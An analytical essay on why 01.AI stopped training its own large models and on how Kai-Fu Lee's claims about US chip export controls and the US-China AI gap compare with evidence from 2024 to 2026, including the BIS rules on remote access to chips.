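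Lee gave three reasons for the change of direction: only large companies could keep developing very large models, the gains from scaling were slowing, and start-ups had to show that they could earn money. Chips were not among them, but when the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic train their own teacher models, he replied that Chinese companies faced chip limits and raised far less money than similar American ones. The controls may have made it more expensive to continue, but they did not make it impossible, since Alibaba took on the very large models under the same controls and other Chinese start-ups also kept training.

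### A shortage of money

The financial evidence is stronger. At $200 million to $300 million a year, the larger cluster would have cost 14 to 21 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue. A year's cost would have used up most or all of the $250 million round that Lee was completing in May 2024. Liao (2023) reported in *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says* that training and computing costs had earlier put the company tens of millions of dollars in debt, before Alibaba Cloud led a funding round.

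ByteDance reportedly planned to invest $7 billion in AI models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups combined had raised. Lee said that a start-up spending $500 million a year would face hard questions from investors even if it had raised more than $1 billion. He thought losses of five, ten or twenty times revenue would be impossible to defend. In March 2025 he told Bloomberg that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models", meaning expensive foundation models.

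Z.ai and MiniMax, two other start-ups from the group of six, have since listed in Hong Kong, so investors were willing to back some Chinese model developers. 01.AI might also have raised enough to keep training large models if Lee had been willing to accept years of heavy losses. *对话李开复* ("A conversation with Kai-Fu Lee") (Song, 2026) describes 01.AI as the only one of the six that did not raise money often. It is unclear whether investors were unwilling to fund the company or Lee chose not to ask them.

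Slowing gains from scale are a weaker explanation. Lee estimated that going from one GPU to ten yields the value of 9.5, while going from 100,000 to a million may yield the value of only 300,000. But even 100,000 GPUs is 50 times as many as the cluster that trained Yi-Lightning had. His estimates are a reason to doubt the largest American projects, but they are little help in judging whether 01.AI should have expanded from 2,000 GPUs to 10,000. He also told 36Kr in the same week that doubt about scaling laws was not the reason for the decision.

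### Free competition from DeepSeek

In July 2026 Lee placed more emphasis on DeepSeek in explaining the change of business. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports that he attributed it to the previous year's "DeepSeek moment", which had changed the costs of training AI. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* also dates his move away from building models to DeepSeek's open-weight releases.

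The dates rule out competition from DeepSeek as the main cause of the first decision. Lee had abandoned the larger model by June 2024, and 01.AI told its staff about their transfer shortly before DeepSeek-V3 came out and about a month before R1. DeepSeek had already published good open models in 2024, including V2.5, which came close to Yi-Lightning, so competition may have played some part. But in January 2025 Lee was still saying that open models could not replace his own.

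DeepSeek explains the second decision much better. Once customers could download an excellent model for free, 01.AI could recover the cost of training its own only if its model was clearly better or cheaper to run. This was the condition Lee had set for stopping, and R1 appeared within weeks. DeepSeek also made fundraising harder, since investors had less reason to fund a model that would compete with a free one. It also gave 01.AI something to sell, because companies that wanted DeepSeek needed help using it.

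Lee's other accounts from 2026 are about money and the odds of success. In June he told Song that leaving foundation models was essentially a business judgement. He called the field a "war of resources" that would end with a few companies, and said he had asked himself how much money it would take to come first, how likely 01.AI was to succeed, and whether the fight still suited the company. In July he told Bloomberg that only a few companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" could justify building models from scratch.

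By then he was preparing to sell shares, and a business judgement sounds better to investors than a shortage of cash or chips. Still, he had said much the same in January 2025, and the company's finances support his explanation. A "war of resources" can also be about chips, so the export controls may have been one of the things that made the contest expensive. Lack of money is the best-supported reason 01.AI gave up very large models in 2024, and DeepSeek is the best-supported reason it gave up the smaller ones in 2025.

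### 01.AI in late 2026

01.AI now fine-tunes Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, for businesses and governments. It has about 240 employees and does roughly half its business outside China. Song reports orders of about 500 million yuan in 2025 and 1.5 billion yuan in 2026, though orders are not yet revenue. In September 2026 the company closed public access to its model platform, and in October it announced an investment of hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, where it will move its headquarters, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). Chang's *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (2026) reports that the company is restructuring its offshore holdings for a Hong Kong listing in 2027. Some of the proceeds would pay for the costly infrastructure behind its AI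 services, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* ("01.AI, one of the six AI tigers, seeks Hong Kong listing next year").

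## Lee's claims about the controls and the US-China gap, tested against the evidence

01.AI now depends on other Chinese companies' open-weight models, so it needs them to stay close to the leading American models. Lee has been publicly estimating the US-China gap since March 2024, when 01.AI still trained its own large models. He has also come to argue that the export controls have done little to hold China back.

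### Lee's estimates, 2024 to 2026

Lee gave the gap in months each time, but he did not always compare the same things:

- In March 2024 he compared 01.AI itself with American companies such as OpenAI. He said it had cut the gap from eight years to less than 12 months in a single year, according to Fortune China.
- In May 2024 he put Yi-Large about six months behind the best American models, at the briefing that Wenxuecity transcribed.
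- In March 2025 he spoke about China as a whole. It had been six to nine months behind in everything, he told Reuters, and was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some specific areas (The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* carried the interview).
- In 2026 he went back to six to nine months for Chinese models in general, in Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*.
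- In November 2026 he estimated that Chinese open-weight models were six to 12 months behind those of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*.

Lee explained that he based the May 2024 figure on Chatbot Arena, which Yi-Large had just entered in seventh place. Nearly all the models above it dated from 2024, and it beat every model released before November 2023, so he concluded that 01.AI was six months behind. The method is reasonable, but he applied it to only one leaderboard.

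The "eight years" came from a different calculation. At a briefing in May, Lee spoke of a gap of seven to ten years, counting from when Google and OpenAI began their research on large models. 01.AI's Wenhao Huang said at the same briefing that the company had never been that far behind. Most of the catch-up in Lee's account comes from measuring the initial gap and the later gap in different ways.

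Lee's March 2025 estimate of a three-month gap referred mainly to reasoning models. OpenAI had released a preview of its first one in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, so his estimate was only slightly optimistic. His later estimate of "six to 12" months covers whole models, so the increase doesn't prove that China fell back. His two estimates from 2026 are easier to compare, and the upper end rose from nine months to 12.

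### Other measures of the gap

Epoch AI calculates the lag in a similar way to Lee but uses many tests. It fits a statistical model to the results of dozens of benchmarks to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. It then measures how long Chinese developers took to reach a level that an American model had already reached. In January 2026 it reported an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

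Lee's broader estimates fit these numbers well. But any such measure depends on release dates, and a company may withhold its best model for months. In the Capgemini interview, Lee gave the example of Mythos, which Anthropic had at first offered only to leading American technology firms. If American developers hold models back for longer than Chinese developers do, the real gap is wider than the gap between released models.

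More recent estimates come from journalists and point to a growing lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. Both are judgements about where the gap is heading and are weaker evidence than a measurement.

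Lee also told Capgemini that Chinese models were 90% to 95% as capable as American ones, which means little without a named test. If the best model completes 96 of 100 tasks, a model that is "95% as capable" completes about 91, so it fails about nine tasks while the best model fails four. That is a large difference for a company that wants software to work unattended.

People also disagree about how much a lag of six to 12 months matters. In a December 2025 talk at Stanford, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World*, Lee argued that spending a trillion dollars to be first is a poor investment if six companies reach the same level within that time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) attributes the opposing view to Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, who expect AI to take over the work of building its successors. On this view, a developer that reached that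 point a few months early could pull away from everyone else. Lee's argument holds if progress stays gradual enough for followers to copy each step.

### From "double-edged sword" to "failed"

In March 2025 Lee called the controls a "double edged sword". He told Reuters that they caused short-term difficulties but also forced Chinese companies to innovate under constraints, and gave DeepSeek as his example.

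At Stanford nine months later, Lee called the controls a "nuisance". He said the United States was denying Chinese companies the chance to train the very largest models, which they did not want to train and probably could not afford. He accepted that a company planning to spend a billion dollars might be unable to get the chips, but said that some of these companies were multinationals and that ByteDance could easily train in another country.

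By July 2026, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Lee was saying that the controls had "failed" to contain China, according to an AI-assisted profile that the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI published alongside the Stanford transcript. He also blamed any GPU shortage on frugality or insufficient supply rather than the controls, according to the profile. This distinction is strange because export controls work by restricting supply.

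Lee was less certain in the Capgemini interview, also from 2026, where he repeated that the controls were double-edged and said "the jury is still out". In another remark, in the archive under *Kai-Fu Lee*, he said he had once thought the controls might work because training takes a lot of chips, and that people had underestimated how clever Chinese engineers were.

In November 2026, Lee told Fortune it was a misconception that the controls were the main reason Chinese companies build models that need less compute. He said Chinese companies are "born to make money" and have different priorities from American ones. Yet in the same interview he said the restrictions had shaped their strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources.

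Lee has a commercial interest in Chinese models being seen as competitive. 01.AI planned to use Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, and customers and investors would worry if they expected the models in its products to fall behind. He advised nearly every country except the United States and China to take a leading open model and train it further for a few million dollars, which is close to what 01.AI offers governments. In September 2026 he described Chinese open models as the best technology of six months ago at a third of the price, according to 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026) ("Kai-Fu Lee: Chinese AI will win the battle for global coverage through open source and extreme efficiency"). Still, he readily says that the United States is "way ahead" on breakthroughs, and his November 2026 estimate was less favourable to China than his previous one.

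### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers efficient

Lee's claims seem to contradict each other. If the controls are not the main reason for Chinese frugality, they can hardly deserve the credit for Chinese efficiency. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a company can be short of chips or short of money. The compute it can use is

compute = min(B / p, S)

where B is its budget, p is the price of a GPU-hour and S is the number of GPU-hours that anyone will sell or rent to it. When the budget runs out first, cutting S makes no difference until S falls below B / p. The controls can still hurt such a company by raising p.

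01.AI ran short of money before it ran short of chips. Lee thinks the same is true of the whole Chinese industry. In one of the archived remarks, he called Chinese companies "poor" and said they raised less than 10% of what the American giants did, so they tried to train with less than 10% of the compute and had to "squeeze everything".

That is a poor description of Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, which have large profits and can afford more chips than they can get. It doesn't fit DeepSeek either, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. Lee is describing companies like his own, while the richest Chinese developers are limited more by the controls than by money.

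His November argument also weakens his earlier one. If Chinese companies would have been frugal anyway, the controls did not make them frugal and only harmed them. Removing the controls would then give them more chips without making them more wasteful.

Scarcity is also only part of the reason Chinese models are cheap. Lee told the Stanford audience that once an American company releases something new, others work out how it was done, find another route to a similar result, or "just distill the models", meaning they train their own model on the answers of a better one. He asked why they shouldn't let somebody else spend the money, then learn from them. A follower avoids paying for most of the failed experiments. So even if Lee is right that DeepSeek may have only 1% to 3% of its American rivals' GPU power, that doesn't mean DeepSeek could have reached the same point first with so little.

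Chinese developers publish many of their efficient methods along with their models, so an American company with ten times the compute can use them too.

### US rules from April 2025 to May 2026

The controls that Lee judged in July 2026 were looser in one important respect than those of October 2023. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a processing score of about 2,400, half the limit. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too. That July it reversed this policy and promised to grant licences.

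In between, on 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide controls on chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* adds that the bureau warned companies the same day that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked breaking US export law.

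On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made a bigger concession. It ended the presumption of denial for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and began to judge applications to sell them to China case by case. Nvidia's H200, one of the bureau's two examples, scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score. Applicants had to certify that there was enough supply for American buyers, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and guard against remote use by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

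On 31 May the bureau issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The October 2023 rule had already required this, but the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure which older provisions still applied.

### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

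Large companies bought chips ahead of the rules, as 01.AI had done. In May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models.

Stockpiled chips stayed useful for a long time. Moonshot, another of the six start-ups that once included 01.AI, kept training large models. It said in its technical report on Kimi K2, released in July 2025, that it had used H800s. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as Yi-Lightning's. The US had banned exports of the H800 to China 21 months earlier, but the chip was still enough to train one of the best open models of its day. Lee called K2's successor, Kimi K3, "excellent".

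Other chips arrived illegally. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $30,000 each, that would be about 330,000 GPUs, or fewer if many are newer, more expensive models. This figure is rough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

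Renting remote access to chips was easier still. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes such access as a loophole in the controls. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of selling it to Chinese customers. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms in South-East Asia on the Entity List, its register of companies that need a licence to receive American goods.

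Saying that the controls "failed" is therefore ambiguous. Good Chinese models are evidence that the controls, as the United States enforced them, left Chinese developers with enough chips to stay within a year of the leaders. Many of these developers were using Nvidia chips, so their models are not evidence that chips don't matter.

If the leaks in the export controls stay open, Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six times as much AI compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use at home and abroad. If the US government stopped smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the ratio would be 12. About half of the compute that Chinese companies would otherwise have in 2027 therefore depends on routes that the US government could close.

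A rough conversion of these ratios into time assumes that the leaders' training runs quadruple in size every year and that developers on both sides put the same share of their country's compute into their largest run. A sixfold disadvantage then means reaching any given size about 15 months late, and doubling the disadvantage adds six months. The measured lag is about half of 15 months, and the efficiency and imitation that Lee describes could explain the difference. The calculation also suggests that strict enforcement could delay Chinese developers by several more months.

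Under strict enforcement, Rhodium Group's ratio for 2030 ranges from five to 17, depending on how quickly China can make its own chips. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 because they had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. But Huang's company was losing sales, and a ban on selling its best chips to China would reduce its share there even if the ban worked perfectly. At Stanford, Lee said that Chinese chips were good enough to run models but that, except perhaps for Huawei's, they could not really be used for training.

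*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin and Triolo, 2026) found that limits on compute were real and that Chinese companies were adapting to work around them. This fits the evidence up to autumn 2026 better than Lee's claim that the controls "failed".

### The November 2026 rule and its first effects

The Commerce Department closed the rental route in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The bureau decides on licences case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

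The bureau also began to require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, but it made an exception for American companies. The bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

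"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them in one data centre or in several that operators have linked to work as one. A Chinese start-up could still rent 760 H100s abroad, less than half the cluster that trained Yi-Lightning in a month, and repeat that run in about 12 weeks. A run the size of GPT-4's would take it more than three years. The rule therefore still allows Chinese companies to train models like those 01.AI used to make, and it most restricts companies trying to reach the frontier.

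Those companies soon reported trouble. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba, which had taken over 01.AI's work on very large models, expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to return to its previous pace only in 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports both statements and the view of Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, that the chip curbs are delaying Chinese models.

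The new rule can't have caused much of this yet. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and after that they risk losing access to future chips. The companies were describing what they expected. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* (2026) reports that American AI companies were also clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on, and Parekh lists distillation among them. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from losing the chips and how much from losing American models' answers to train on.
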